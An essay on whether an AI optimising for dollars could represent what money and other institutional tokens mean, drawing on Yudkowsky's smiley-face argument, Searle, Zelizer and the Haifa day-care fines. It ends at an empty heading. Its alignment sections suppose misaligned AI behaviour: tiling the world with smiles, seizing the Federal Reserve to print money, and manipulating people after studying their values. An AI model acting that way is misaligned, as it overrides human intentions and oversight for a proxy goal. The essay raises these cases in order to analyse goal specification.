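# Whether optimising AI systems can represent the social meaning of money and other institutional tokens

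## An AI told to maximise dollars: the question and its background

Money works only because people accept it. A baker takes a banknote for bread because other people will take it from the baker. Votes, school grades and title deeds likewise count only among people who honour them under shared rules. Things and records that depend on acceptance in this way are institutional tokens. Money also has a social meaning, which is what a payment signifies to the people involved. The same fifty pounds can be a wage, a gift, a fine or a bribe. A computer program can read a bank balance to the penny without grasping any of this. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to get AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, therefore have reason to ask whether a system that pursues a goal can represent what a token depends on, and whether it would act differently if it did.

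Two readers of a blog argued over a version of that question in August 2008, in the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories*. Yudkowsky writes about the risks of advanced AI and co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of the readers, Tim Tyler, thought companies were more likely to build early AIs to increase the companies' value than to promote human happiness, and pointed to stock-picking programs. His comment ended, "A utility function measured in dollars seems fairly unambiguous." A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes a system is to prefer. Tyler later developed the idea into an essay, *The Awakening Marketplace*, on the website Lotus Artificial Life.

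Another reader replied that such a function would fairly unambiguously lead to decisions bad for humans, unless the AI also had a sophisticated understanding of what dollars are. Dollars mean something to people because they are "tokens in a vast, partly consensual and partially reified game", where "reified" means that people treat the game's pieces as things in their own right. Training an AI to understand dollars as more than data points would then be about as hard as training it to assess human happiness perfectly.

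Tyler's comment is about whether anyone can tell how many dollars there are, while the reply is about what happens to people when a machine acts on the count. The argument of the essay above the reply, which was about smiles, explains why the reply uses happiness as its comparison.

### Smiles and the boundary people want

Yudkowsky was criticising a plan by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, proposed that engineers first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their innate values. The two had disagreed about this for years. Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, was already answering the objection that a euphoria drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy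 such a goal. Yudkowsky added that the scheme would appear to work until the AI had the power to replace people with mannequins. In a later version of the objection, molecule-sized smiley faces tiling the galaxy took the place of the mannequins. Hibbard (2006) replied that a superintelligence would read human expressions more accurately than any person does, and that pictures of smiley faces would certainly not fool it.

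*Magical Categories* answers that retort. Yudkowsky argues that telling two images apart is trivial, since a computer need only check whether the pixels differ. Deciding which category a new image belongs to is harder, because many possible category boundaries fit the examples the machine has already seen.

The essay makes the point by counting possible concepts. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. Each way of dividing those images into smiles and non-smiles is a possible concept, so the number of concepts is 2 raised to the number of images. With only two pixels, there are four images and sixteen concepts. If three of the images are labelled, two concepts fit the labels, and they disagree about the fourth image. At any size, exactly half of the concepts that fit the labels classify a given unseen image as a smile. How the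 learner classifies that image therefore depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some generalisations to others, which may not match what the user had in mind.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story about an army project. Researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then sorts another 100 photographs perfectly. In the Pentagon's tests it does no better than chance, because the tanks had been photographed on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The counting argument does not depend on the story, which Yudkowsky says may not be true. A reader who later traced its citations found no original source and suspected it was an urban legend.

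Now suppose the training set holds smiles on one side and frowns, cats, boats and cars on the other. Years later the machine, grown far more capable, meets galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smiley faces. A concept that counts the molecular faces as smiles fits the old labels as well as one that leaves them out. People reject the first concept at once, but on Yudkowsky's account they do so because they know what they want the machine to do. Somebody sorting paintings would happily say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, though she is only paint. The boundary moves with the purpose, and Yudkowsky calls a category like this "unnatural". New technology makes it worse. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece hold no information about whether switching off life support is murder, since nobody who labelled them would have had to think about it. (Money has cases of the same kind. Coins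 and pebbles from the same period, however carefully sorted, would settle nothing about whether a bank balance is money.)

Yudkowsky blames two habits for the neglect of this problem. People underestimate how complicated their own concepts are, because they weigh borderline cases without noticing. They also assume that any intelligent system would find a conclusion stupid if they do. These habits lead designers to rely on a "magical category", a simple word that they expect to produce all the behaviour they want.

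The counting argument has been a poor forecast of what machines could learn from examples. One commenter objected at the time that the reasoning implied learning from examples could never work, when it often does. Within its limits, that objection seems right, because the argument shows that a learner needs some bias but doesn't show whether the biases of real learners are bad. Some sixteen years later, a reader writing as TurnTrout made the same objection with better evidence. The reader gave the molecular smiley faces example to a large language model, and it did not make the mistake.

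The essay makes a further argument that the language model's answer does not address. Suppose Hibbard did convey a concept that covers exactly the faces a person would call smiling. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it was strong enough, Yudkowsky writes, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. The outcome would be horrible even though the AI classified every face correctly, because correct classification was never what people wanted from it. An AI that could identify genuine dollars perfectly could fail in the same way. A later commenter in the thread imagined one that seizes the Federal Reserve to issue unlimited notes, or sets up an oil bank that issues vouchers for far more oil than it holds.

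### What the machine knows and what it is after

A few terms help distinguish these failures. An optimiser is a system that chooses actions by how well it expects them to achieve a goal. Its world model represents how things are and what its actions would cause. In the 2003 exchange, Hibbard called a simulation model of the world the essence of intelligence. The optimiser's utility function assigns a value U(*o*) to each outcome *o*. For each action *a*, the world model gives the probability P(*o* | *a*) of each outcome, and the optimiser takes the action with the largest sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over all outcomes.

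Tyler's suggestion amounts to setting U(*o*) equal to the number of dollars in the outcome. This is a formally valid utility function, but people who use dollars don't appear to have it. A machine with this function would be indifferent between a certain billion dollars and an even chance of two billion or nothing, because both have an expected value of one billion. Most people would take the certain billion. The usual explanation, which the economists Alaoui and Penta describe and which goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, is that people value what the first billion can buy much more than what the second can buy. On this reading, people value the purchases, and dollars are a proxy for that value.

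Nobody needs dollars to write down a utility function. The essay *Pinpointing Utility* shows how to construct one from choices between gambles. Suppose someone is indifferent between a tasty sandwich and a 1 in 500 chance of being a whale for a day, and also between the sandwich and a 30 per cent chance of sun instead of the usual rain. To be consistent, they must also be indifferent between certain sun and a 1 in 150 chance of being a whale for a day. The preferences set the scale, and money is involved only if someone includes it among the outcomes.

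*The Awakening Marketplace* conflates the two scales. Tyler calls money the means humans have developed for representing utility, and observes that traders act as though they were maximising it. His main example is James Simons, who earned an estimated $2.8 billion in 2007, essentially by using computers to trade stocks. But the essay also reports the criticism that money is an inaccurate proxy for what people really want. Tyler, the strongest advocate of dollars in the thread, thus came to acknowledge at least part of the worry in the reply.

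Dollars appear in both the world model and the utility function of an optimiser of this kind. The world model can include the banks, employers and shopkeepers connected to dollars, and what each of these expects of the others. The utility function may treat them as a bare number. The formula does not require the two to match, and adding detail to the world model does not change the utility function. Specification means stating or training a goal so that the system pursues what its designers intended. Tyler's "unambiguous" covers only a small part of this, because a goal can be clear and still be the wrong one.

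The word "token" has other uses that could cause confusion. In a language model, a token is a fragment of text, and AI companies came to charge their customers by the token, as Semafor explained in 2026. Rachel O'Dwyer, interviewed in Right Click Save's *The True Value of Tokens*, uses the word only for means of exchange with conditions attached, such as food stamps, relief vouchers and the beer tokens of student bars without an alcohol licence. Institutional tokens include all of these, as well as ordinary banknotes and votes, even though nobody is supposed to exchange votes.

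### Three questions in one exchange

With these terms defined, we can divide the reply to Tyler into separate claims about understanding what dollars are, about decisions that are bad for humans, and about how hard the training would be. The reply presents them as a single matter.

Whether a system can represent what money depends on is a question about its world model. The sharpest exchange on it in the thread was between Yudkowsky and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Legg held that intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions, so a superintelligent machine would learn good models of happiness, kindness and human ethics simply from living among people. Yudkowsky agreed in part. He argued that poisons don't form a natural group based on their own properties, because what makes a substance poisonous is how it interacts with the complicated human body,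 but that a machine could still learn the category by testing its boundary with experiments. He thought that learning what is truly right was a different case because, to predict or manipulate people, a machine needs to know only what they believe is right and what they can be talked into.

Money seems more like poison than like rightness, because a system can predict whether a shopkeeper will take a note and check the result. Such predictions are useful to a system that trades. Whether a payment leaves the people involved better off is further from what a trader needs to know.

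Even if a system can represent what money means to people, its goal may not refer to that meaning. Legg argued that a machine with good models of human ethics need not take them as its goal. It could still turn the world into happy faces if that were its goal, though it would not do so by mistake. Yudkowsky used this point against Hibbard's plan, arguing that a superintelligence rewarded for smiles will go on pursuing them even if it does not confuse them with happiness. By the same reasoning, a machine whose utility function counts dollars will pursue dollars even if it clearly distinguishes them from the things people want them for.

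The disagreement continued four years later in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012). Hibbard thought it reasonable to expect machines much more intelligent than humans to learn what humans value. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, largely agreed but answered that capability is distinct from motivation. One reader thought the two were talking past each other, and noted that a hostile machine might study human values closely in order to manipulate people. The same distinction came up in responses to TurnTrout's test. Paul Crowley replied that the language model had been trained to give answers that human raters score highly, so a sensible answer about smiley faces was to be expected and was no evidence about a machine built to maximise smiles. Another reader objected that Crowley assumed the model pursues high ratings, an assumption TurnTrout disputes. Neither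 side doubted that the model could tell a good outcome from a bad one.

The remaining question is how hard it is to get the goal right. Legg suspected that it would not be very hard once the machine had good concepts, because engineers could open up its "brain", find the concept of happiness or kindness, and connect the goal to it. Yudkowsky questioned which concept they would find. An apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and an economic resource, and no single abstraction is correct for every purpose. A dollar is at least as ambiguous. It is a printed note, a claim on goods and something a grandmother puts in a birthday card, and a designer who asks for dollars has not yet specified which of these the goal refers to. The comparison with happiness is also relevant to choosing the goal, though the reply to Tyler presents it as a point about understanding. As worded, the comparison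 sets a much lower standard for dollars ("more than data points") than for happiness, which the machine must assess faultlessly.

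## What makes something money

The reader who answered Tyler wanted an AI to understand dollars as "more than data points", but did not say what more there is to understand. Philosophers and economists have explained this in several ways. Most agree that money depends on how people treat it, but they disagree about what that treatment consists of, and even about whether a bank balance is a thing at all.

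### Searle's formula

The philosopher John Searle uses the term "status function" for a function that a thing can perform only because people accept that it has a certain status. He introduced the idea in a 1995 book with the example of a wall that keeps strangers out because they can't get over it. Suppose the wall crumbles to a line of stones, and the neighbours go on treating the line as the edge of the territory. The stones still keep strangers out, though anyone could step across them. Money is Searle's favourite example of a status function. He points out in *Human Social Reality and Language* that a pocket knife works because of its physical structure. A twenty-euro note buys a meal because people accept it as money, not because of its physical structure.

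Searle's formula for how people assign such a status is "X counts as Y in context C". Bills issued by the Bureau of Engraving and Printing (X), for example, count as money (Y) in the United States (C). Brute facts, such as a bill being made of paper, do not depend on institutions, while institutional facts, such as its being a twenty-dollar bill, hold only because people collectively accept them. People can apply the formula to its own results. Certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering certain sentences counts as making a promise, some promises count as contracts, and one kind of contract counts as getting married. Institutional facts also depend on one another. Searle's employer, the Regents of the University of California, puts money in his bank account, and he uses it to pay income tax and credit card bills. The Regents, the tax and the card all have status functions too, so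 it would be hard to explain what his money does without mentioning other institutions.

Rules of this form differ from rules that only regulate something people would do anyway. *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics* (Larue, 2022) illustrates the difference with the rule that people must drive on the left, since people could drive without any rule about sides. Chess, however, would not exist without its rules, and people would just be moving pieces of wood around. Searle calls the rules of chess constitutive, and he thinks money depends on constitutive rules in the same way.

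People can accept a status without approving of it or even thinking about it. Searle observes that status functions tend to work best when people take them so much for granted that they hardly notice them. But unlike a mountain, a status exists only if somebody represents it. When officials print on a dollar bill that it is legal tender, they make this true by declaring it, and everyone who later treats the bill as money helps to keep it true.

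People give one another rights, duties and permissions when they accept a status. Searle calls these deontic powers, and they provide reasons to act that don't depend on what anyone feels like doing. Searle had promised to give a lecture, so he had a reason to get out of bed that morning even if he would rather have gone to a museum. A debtor has the same kind of reason to repay.

In *The Social Ontology of Money*, Hindriks notes that having money gives a person the power to change who owns what, provided that the other person is willing to sell. Nobody is obliged to trade with her just because she has money. Hindriks also notes that Searle's formula does not mention these powers, so he divides each constitutive rule in two. A base rule gives the conditions something must meet to be money in a particular place, such as who printed it. A status rule gives the powers that come with being money,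 such as the power to settle debts. Dollars and the squirrel pelts of medieval Finland have different base rules but the same status rule.

### A lost note, a forgery and a bank balance

On Searle's account, a banknote that slips behind a skirting board and is forgotten is still money. People accept a rule about all notes from a certain printer, and the lost note meets the rule's conditions even if nobody has that particular note in mind. It could also stop being money without anything happening to it, if the central bank withdrew the series.

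The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that money is never a thing, only a power that people have to get goods without interference. Notes without owners are a problem for this view. Hindriks imagines someone who, on becoming a hermit, throws all their cash into the air in a city square and declares that it belongs to whoever catches it. While the notes are falling, nobody has that power, yet the notes still seem to be money.

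In *The Construction of Social Reality*, Smith and Searle (2003) disagree about a forger who floods Albania with fake dollars. People there accept the notes, so they count as dollars in Albania, but an American bank would reject them. Smith concludes that being a dollar is different from counting as one. Searle replies that this difference also depends on what people accept. In his view, calling a note fake means that it fails the criteria people prefer for counting notes as dollars, and that those criteria should override what people are actually doing.

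This reply seems right, but it complicates the formula. The people in Albania accept each fake note without hesitation, so Searle can call the notes fake only if the general rule that people accept overrides their acceptance of particular notes. The same rule makes the lost note money, though nobody treats it as money.

In 1995 Searle thought that a bank balance fitted the formula because a physical object, a blip on a computer disk, counted as money. Smith objected that the blip only represents the money, since nobody can buy anything with the blip itself. Searle agreed, and said that credit cards also only represent money. In his later lecture he says that most money has no physical existence. The bank has no drawer with the customer's name on it, and when a balance changes, only the bank's record changes.

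The concession leaves "X counts as Y" without an X. Hindriks rejects the idea that the balance is an abstract object, like a number, because abstract objects don't seem to cause anything, whereas money can cause a bank run. Drawing partly on Cohen's proposal, he suggests that a balance is a property of the person who has it, namely an amount of purchasing power, and that the bank's record represents that property, while notes and coins are still objects.

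Larue thinks Searle conceded too quickly. Bank records are stored on physical servers, and if every bank lost every record, the deposits would be gone, just as a hundred-dollar bill is gone once it burns. Critics object that making a hundred copies of the records would not make the customers a hundred times richer. Larue answers that signing three copies of an employment contract does not create three jobs either. That answer appears to help the critics, since the job is not identical to any of the copies. But a balance may depend on a record that the bank and its customers treat as authoritative without being the same thing as the record, in which case losing the records would destroy deposits even though copying them would not create more.

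### Rules, incentives and documents

Searle describes what people accept but says less about why they keep accepting it. Hindriks and Guala (2014), in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, use game theory to explain why. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. Suppose two farmers want the same piece of land. If both use it, they fight and get 0 each. If neither uses it, each gets 1. If only one uses it, the user gets 2 and the other farmer gets 1. Either farmer using the land while the other keeps off is an equilibrium, but the game doesn't determine which farmer should use it.

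The farmers can settle who uses the land with a signal both can see, such as who arrived first. Each uses the land when first and keeps off otherwise, and neither can gain by breaking the pattern. If each arrives first half the time, their average payoff is 1.5, compared with 1 if each decides by tossing a coin.

Male speckled wood butterflies follow a similar pattern when they compete for patches of sunlight, and the male already in possession nearly always defeats an intruder. Hindriks and Guala deny that this is an institution, because the butterflies can follow only this one pattern. People can put a pattern into words, teach it to each other and replace it. On this view, an institution is a set of rules in equilibrium, meaning that people represent the rules to themselves and have reason to follow them as long as others do.

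Hindriks and Guala argue that constitutive rules are ordinary rules with a label added. For example, they split the rule that whoever first occupies land has the right to use it into two rules, that whoever first occupies land owns it and that an owner has the right to use it. The word "owns" saves a great deal of effort, especially when many rules involve it, but people would behave the same way without the word.

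Searle rejects the reduction. The farmers' strategies specify when to use the land and when to keep off it, but include no right. The right appears only when Hindriks and Guala summarise the strategies in a sentence, so Searle thinks they have assumed what they needed to derive. According to Larue, Searle also denies that an equilibrium is enough for an institution, since people who row a boat in time with each other are in equilibrium but have not created an institution.

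Searle seems right about the two strategies. A pattern in which nobody gains by trespassing is different from one in which trespassers have wronged somebody. Hindriks and Guala could add the missing attitudes, because they define collective acceptance broadly, as whatever states of mind institutions require. But they could not then claim that the strategies alone explain the institution.

Their view better explains rules that people ignore. On many American highways with a limit of 65 miles per hour, drivers go up to 75 and the police tolerate it, so someone who knew only the statute would predict drivers' speeds poorly.

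In *What is Money?*, Smit, Buekens and du Plessis explain institutional objects entirely in terms of actions and incentives. A traffic light is a traffic light because it gives drivers reason to stop at red and go at green. "Incentive" here means any reason a person has for acting, whether or not anyone arranged it. In *Cigarettes, Dollars and Bitcoins*, they define money by why people acquire it. Trading becomes easier if everyone settles on the same thing to accept in exchange, and money is whatever people typically acquire to get that benefit.

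They also argue that money is never the physical note or coin. They imagine a prison where cigarettes serve as money and the inmates are unusually honest and have excellent memories. When a guard steals five cigarettes from one inmate, the others decide to treat the victim as if he still had them. The argument is that he has lost no money, so the cigarettes were only a way of recording how much each inmate had. Hindriks replies that chess players with perfect memories don't need a board, but a wooden chessboard is still a chessboard. The victim would have lost money if the inmates had been forgetful or dishonest.

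In *Rules, Incentivization and the Ontology of Human Society*, Guzmán and Frasser (2023) hold that accounts with and without rules describe institutions about equally well, but they prefer to keep the rules. Forged dollars suggest one reason to agree. A forged note gives shopkeepers the same incentives as a real one until somebody checks it against a rule about who may print notes.

The Italian philosopher Maurizio Ferraris argues that social objects depend on records. He defines a social object as an inscribed act, meaning something that at least two people do and that leaves a trace on paper, in a computer file or in their memories. Cunha, Hübner and de Brito (2021), in *Coupling purposes with status-functions in artificial institutions*, draw on Ferraris to explain how a status outlasts the occasion that created it. People who weren't there can learn the object's purpose from the documents.

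Ferraris can easily explain bank balances and debts, because neither needs a physical object beyond the record. Cases where the records are missing are harder for him to explain. Smith describes a Dutch painting that changed hands in a room in Amsterdam a century ago and turned up ninety years later in the cellars of an Italian family. After a ten-year investigation, the family received documents proving its ownership. If the family owns the painting now, it also owned it during the ninety years when there were no documents. Ferraris could appeal to the memories of the people in the room, but they had presumably died before the ninety years ended.

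### When to accept a token

A simple game in the spirit of the models of money that the economists Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright developed from the late 1980s shows how much acceptance a token needs. In the game, a baker wants shoes, a cobbler wants fish and a fisher wants bread. No two of them can barter, because in every pair one person has nothing the other wants. A token that all three accepted would let them trade.

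The baker has to decide whether to give the fisher a loaf in return for the token. Parting with the loaf costs the baker 4. If the cobbler later accepts the token, the baker gets shoes worth 10, which the baker discounts to 0.9 × 10 = 9 because of the wait. If the cobbler refuses, the token is worth nothing. When the probability that the cobbler accepts is *p*, the baker's expected gain is

9*p* − 4,

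so accepting pays when *p* is above 4/9, or about 44 per cent. If everyone accepts the token, the baker gains 5 by accepting and has no reason to refuse. If everyone refuses it, the baker would lose 4 and has no reason to accept. Both situations are stable. At exactly 4/9 the baker is indifferent, but a slight change in expectations tips people one way or the other.

The token is physically the same in both situations, and so is everyone's taste for bread, fish and shoes. To tell whether the token is money, an observer would also have to know what the traders expect of each other.

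This version gives the baker only one chance to spend the token. If the baker can keep trying, with the same delay before each attempt, the value *V* of holding the token satisfies *V* = 0.9 × [10*p* + (1 − *p*)*V*]. Solving this gives *V* = 9*p* / (0.1 + 0.9*p*), which is more than 4 once *p* passes about 0.07. A token can then circulate even if most people refuse it, although one that everybody refuses is still worthless. Trading also has to be open-ended. If the traders knew who would be offered the token last, that person would refuse it, so the person before would too, and so on back to the baker.

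The Austrian economist Carl Menger, writing in 1892, thought people could go from all refusing something as payment to all accepting it without any agreement. People who barter notice that some goods are easier to sell than others, and begin to accept those goods even when they have no use for them. Others copy the successful traders until one good becomes money. Tieffenbach, who compares Menger with Searle, notes that Menger's view has no place for collective intentionality, the "we" attitude through which, on Searle's account, people give money its status.

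Suppose the token in the game is a pelt, and a baker who can't spend it can wear it, which is worth 3 at today's value. In the version with one chance to spend, the gain from accepting the pelt becomes 9*p* + 3(1 − *p*) − 4, or 6*p* − 1, which is positive when *p* is above one sixth. If wearing the pelt is worth more than 4, the baker should take it even when nobody else will, so universal refusal is no longer stable.

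In *State Theory of Money* (1905), the German economist Georg Friedrich Knapp argued that law creates money, and that what counts as money depends mainly on what the state accepts in payments to itself. Hindriks describes a related view, the credit theory, which holds that states introduced money to make taxes easier to pay and keep its value steady by continuing to accept it. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the baker's next payment is to a tax office, which always accepts the token and cancels a tax bill worth 10. Then *p* is at least 0.5 even if every private trader refuses the token, and the baker gains at least 0.5 by accepting it.

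Searle could accept both accounts of how money originated. As Larue argues, how an institution came about is a question for historians, and the answer may differ from one currency to the next without settling what money is. But Tieffenbach thinks Menger and Searle disagree about money's logical structure as well as its history.

A token that everybody accepts can also fail. If prices rise until the token buys only goods worth 4, then even at *p* = 1 it is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and the baker should keep the loaf. Hindriks reports that Guala thinks such a currency stops being money once people switch to something else, even if it remains the official currency. Larue rejects this definition, arguing that no currency works well for everybody all the time and that nobody can say how well one has to work to qualify. Guala's test is more useful to someone deciding whether to accept the note, but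 a court deciding whether an old debt has been paid would need the official rule.

The game also assumes a lot, including that the baker owns the loaf and that the cobbler won't just grab the token. In *Reflections on the Ontology of Money*, Mäki (2021) describes money as a bundle of causal powers that institutions sustain. Mäki holds that convention plays a large part in which currency people use, but that money in general is not the kind of convention that solves a coordination problem.

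### Votes, grades, title deeds and promises

Other institutional tokens also depend on acceptance, but people do not usually pass them from hand to hand, so it matters more who keeps the record and who has to honour it.

| Token | Who keeps the record | What it is for | Who has to honour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | Nobody; whoever holds the note has the money | Buying things and settling debts | The next person offered it |
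| Bank balance | The bank | Buying things and settling debts | Other banks and their customers |
| Vote | Election officials | Deciding who holds office or which proposal passes | The losing side as well as the winners |
| Grade | The school or university | Showing how well a student has learned something | Employers and other schools |
| Title deed | The owner and, in many countries, a land registry | Showing who may use or sell a property | Buyers, neighbours and courts |
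| Promise | The people involved, in memory or in writing | Letting someone rely on what another person will do | The person who made it |

The acceptance game fits grades fairly well. A student who gives up 4 in effort for a certificate that may lead to a job worth 10 faces the same calculation as the baker, with employers in place of the cobbler. But grades also have to track something that doesn't depend on acceptance. Searle makes this point about driving licences. States may choose different tests, but the rule is meant to ensure that licensed drivers can drive. If a school gave everyone top marks, employers might go on accepting its certificates for a while, even though the certificates no longer showed what they were meant to show.

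The effect of a vote depends on whether people expect others to obey the result. An official who expects the army and the courts to respect a result has good reason to respect it too. Searle thinks all political power depends on acceptance in this way, which is why dictators, who look all-powerful from outside, are so insecure.

Property records can be false or conflict with each other. Smith imagines a murderer who buries a homeowner under her own cellar and alters the title register. Everyone now treats the murderer as the owner, and Smith says the murderer counts as the owner without being the owner. Searle can answer as he did about the forged dollars, by appealing to the criteria people prefer for deciding who owns a house.

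That answer is less helpful when people prefer different criteria. After German reunification, a single house could have three sets of claimants: people who had bought it from the East German state, people who had bought it from the Nazi government in the 1930s and later fled to the West, and Jews who had fled Germany in that decade, or their descendants. On the island of Rügen, up to twelve people claimed the same property. Searle regards such disputes as matters for judges and lawyers, and in the end perhaps for armies, and says that his theory describes what the parties are fighting over. This is fair, but the "context C" in his formula can itself be in dispute.

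Promises fit the acceptance game least well. The obligation outlasts the act of promising without needing a physical object or a third party willing to take the promise in exchange. Searle also argues that one person's duty to keep a promise does not lapse because other people break theirs. In *Developing the incentivized action view of institutional reality*, Smit, Buekens and Du Plessis (2014) extend their account to promises, so that understanding promising means understanding what people do when they promise and their reasons for doing it. Whether those reasons include one for keeping a promise when a person would gain more by breaking it is the same disagreement that Searle has with Hindriks and Guala over rights.

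### What a representation of money has to contain

If Searle is right, a system that represents money must represent the rule for what qualifies as money, who accepts that rule, and the rights and duties that follow. A list of notes and amounts leaves out nearly all of this. Hindriks and Guala would add what people expect of each other and some grasp that people could have settled on a different rule. Without that grasp, the system would be like the butterflies, which follow a rule without understanding that there could be another. On Smit and his colleagues' account, the system only needs to represent people's reasons for accepting the thing in exchange, and rights matter only if they affect those reasons.

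Applying Ferraris's account requires knowing the history of the act and where the record is. Menger's requires knowing how easily a good sells and what it is worth to someone who can't sell it, and Knapp's requires knowing which payments the state will accept. A trading program could summarise most of the information about sales and taxes in estimates of *p* and of what a token will buy, but it could not work out who owes what to whom from those estimates.

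Cunha and colleagues found a related gap in software built on Searle's ideas. Programmers of multi-agent systems, in which many programs interact, have written rules such as "a transfer counts as a payment". In most of these systems, the status "payment" is just a label that other rules refer to. An agent programmed to get a book by looking for "payment" can do so in a bookshop but not in a library, where there is no payment to make. Cunha and colleagues propose attaching an explicit purpose, such as having a book, to each status, so that the agent can search for any status that serves its goal. The agent could then represent what a payment can get it, but not what the payment means to the person on the other side, for whom the same sum might be a wage, a gift or a fine.

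## What a payment means to the people involved

A shopkeeper who takes a banknote rarely asks where the customer got it. The German sociologist Georg Simmel thought this indifference was characteristic of money. In *The Metropolis and Mental Life* (1903), he argued that money has to do only with exchange value, which all goods share, so that differences of quality shrink to the question "How much?" He thought that people in big cities come to treat merchants, customers and servants alike, almost as numbers, whereas emotional relationships depend on each person's individuality.

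Economists usually make a narrower assumption, that money is fungible, meaning that any dollar can replace any other. Morduch (2017), in *Economics and the Social Meaning of Money*, describes this as the standard assumption in analyses of household choices. Under it, if a family receives *w* dollars in wages and *g* dollars in gifts, its spending should depend only on the total, *w* + *g*. Tyler's proposed utility function makes the same assumption, since it depends only on the number of dollars, not on their source.

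### Earmarked money

The sociologist Viviana Zelizer disputed both views in *The Social Meaning of Money* (1994). She argues that people earmark money, setting some of it apart according to its source, its purpose and who gave it to whom. As Morduch summarises the book, people treat charity differently from gambling winnings, and both differently from earnings from a regular job. Households have often distinguished a wife's money from her husband's, with different expectations about how each spouse should spend it.

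Zelizer came to the subject through her research on life insurance, which many people had resisted as unholy "death money", and on children, whose allowances had set off heated debates. In *Twenty Years After The Social Meaning of Money*, she recalls the historical paradox she built the book around. While the American state was working to establish a single national currency, people kept dividing it into different kinds of money.

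Earmarking can be consistent with the economists' view that money is fungible. Suppose a family that spends 300 dollars a month on food receives another 100 dollars marked "for groceries". If it normally spends a tenth of any extra income on food, fungibility predicts that its food spending will rise by 10 dollars. The family can spend the whole gift on groceries and move 90 dollars of its own money to something else. The label changes behaviour only if food spending rises by more than 10 dollars. Morduch reports that earmarking was frequent among low- and moderate-income households at ten sites in the US Financial Diaries project, but households could label money often whether or not the labels changed their spending. Even a label with no effect on the budget can matter to the giver, who may be hurt to learn that the money went on cigarettes.

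Readers often thought Zelizer was describing exceptions, such as housekeeping money and presents, and that Simmel's description of money as colourless still held in the market. She partly blames herself, because she once called her subject "special monies". If she wrote the book today, she would add a chapter on what others might call real money, and she had planned to compare routine pay with bonuses, prizes and commissions. An employer who renames part of a salary a bonus changes what the employee can count on next year, even if the total is the same.

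The sociologist Marion Fourcade, writing in the same collection as Zelizer, adds that people can get these distinctions wrong. Students at Princeton worried that giving cash or presents to less wealthy classmates might seem patronising or leave a friend indebted. They knew what the money would buy but were unsure how it would affect the friendship.

### Fines for late parents

The best-known experiment on the subject took place in ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at four, and when parents were late a teacher had to stay with the children. For four weeks Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pick-ups. Then six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under three dollars, for each child collected more than ten minutes late, while the other four had no fine. At the start of week 17 the six centres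 dropped the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for four more weeks.

| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, fine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled after the centres introduced the fine, and it stayed high after they removed it. The popular explanation is that the fine changed what lateness meant. On this account, parents had seen the teacher who waited as generous and felt they shouldn't take advantage, but now they saw someone providing a service for 10 shekels each time. (The money went to the centre's owner, not the teacher.) Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", explains why lateness did not fall after the fine was removed.

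"A Fine Is a Price" also gives an explanation that involves no change in social meaning. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents had to guess how a centre might respond. Suppose a parent values the extra time at 15 shekels and thinks each late pick-up carries a 1 per cent risk that the centre will expel the child, a loss equivalent to 2,000 shekels. The expected cost of being late is 20 shekels, so the parent comes on time. If the parent concludes from the fine that nothing worse will ever happen, the cost falls to the 10-shekel fine and being late is worthwhile. When the fine ends, the cost is zero. A purely selfish parent would therefore behave as the parents in Haifa did.

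Gneezy and Rustichini say that their data cannot rule out either explanation. The second seems to explain the last four weeks better, because parents who had learned that the centre was lenient had no reason to forget it, while the first needs an extra norm to account for those weeks.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein cited the paper as an example of how readily behavioural economists accept "sexy" results, in a passage reproduced by Econlib. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* with some changes Rubinstein suggested, this time recording each family's lateness. Over 18 weeks, lateness again rose in the six centres with a fine and did not fall when the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before. The follow-up apparently never got beyond a rough draft, according to a reader's comment on the blog post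 *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024).

The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine got the opposite result when it began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) found that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had involved parents in designing the fine and had justified it by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Deschamps and Pénin think this combination preserved the parents' sense of duty. But parents who knew that exclusion was possible could not conclude that a fine was the worst that could happen, so the selfish explanation fits Asnières too. The town also introduced the fine at every centre at once, so there were no centres without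 one for comparison.

Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (2019), adapted the Haifa experiment into an online survey in which people read about a day-care centre and predicted how late they would be. Fines reduced the lateness they predicted, and the survey found no sign of the change in moral attitudes that the popular explanation requires. People may not predict their own lateness well, so this is weaker evidence about behaviour than the two field experiments, but it counts against treating the change of meaning as established. The Haifa result itself seems fairly solid for small flat fines in similar centres, and a prediction based only on the size of the fine would have got the direction wrong.

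### Paid and unpaid effort

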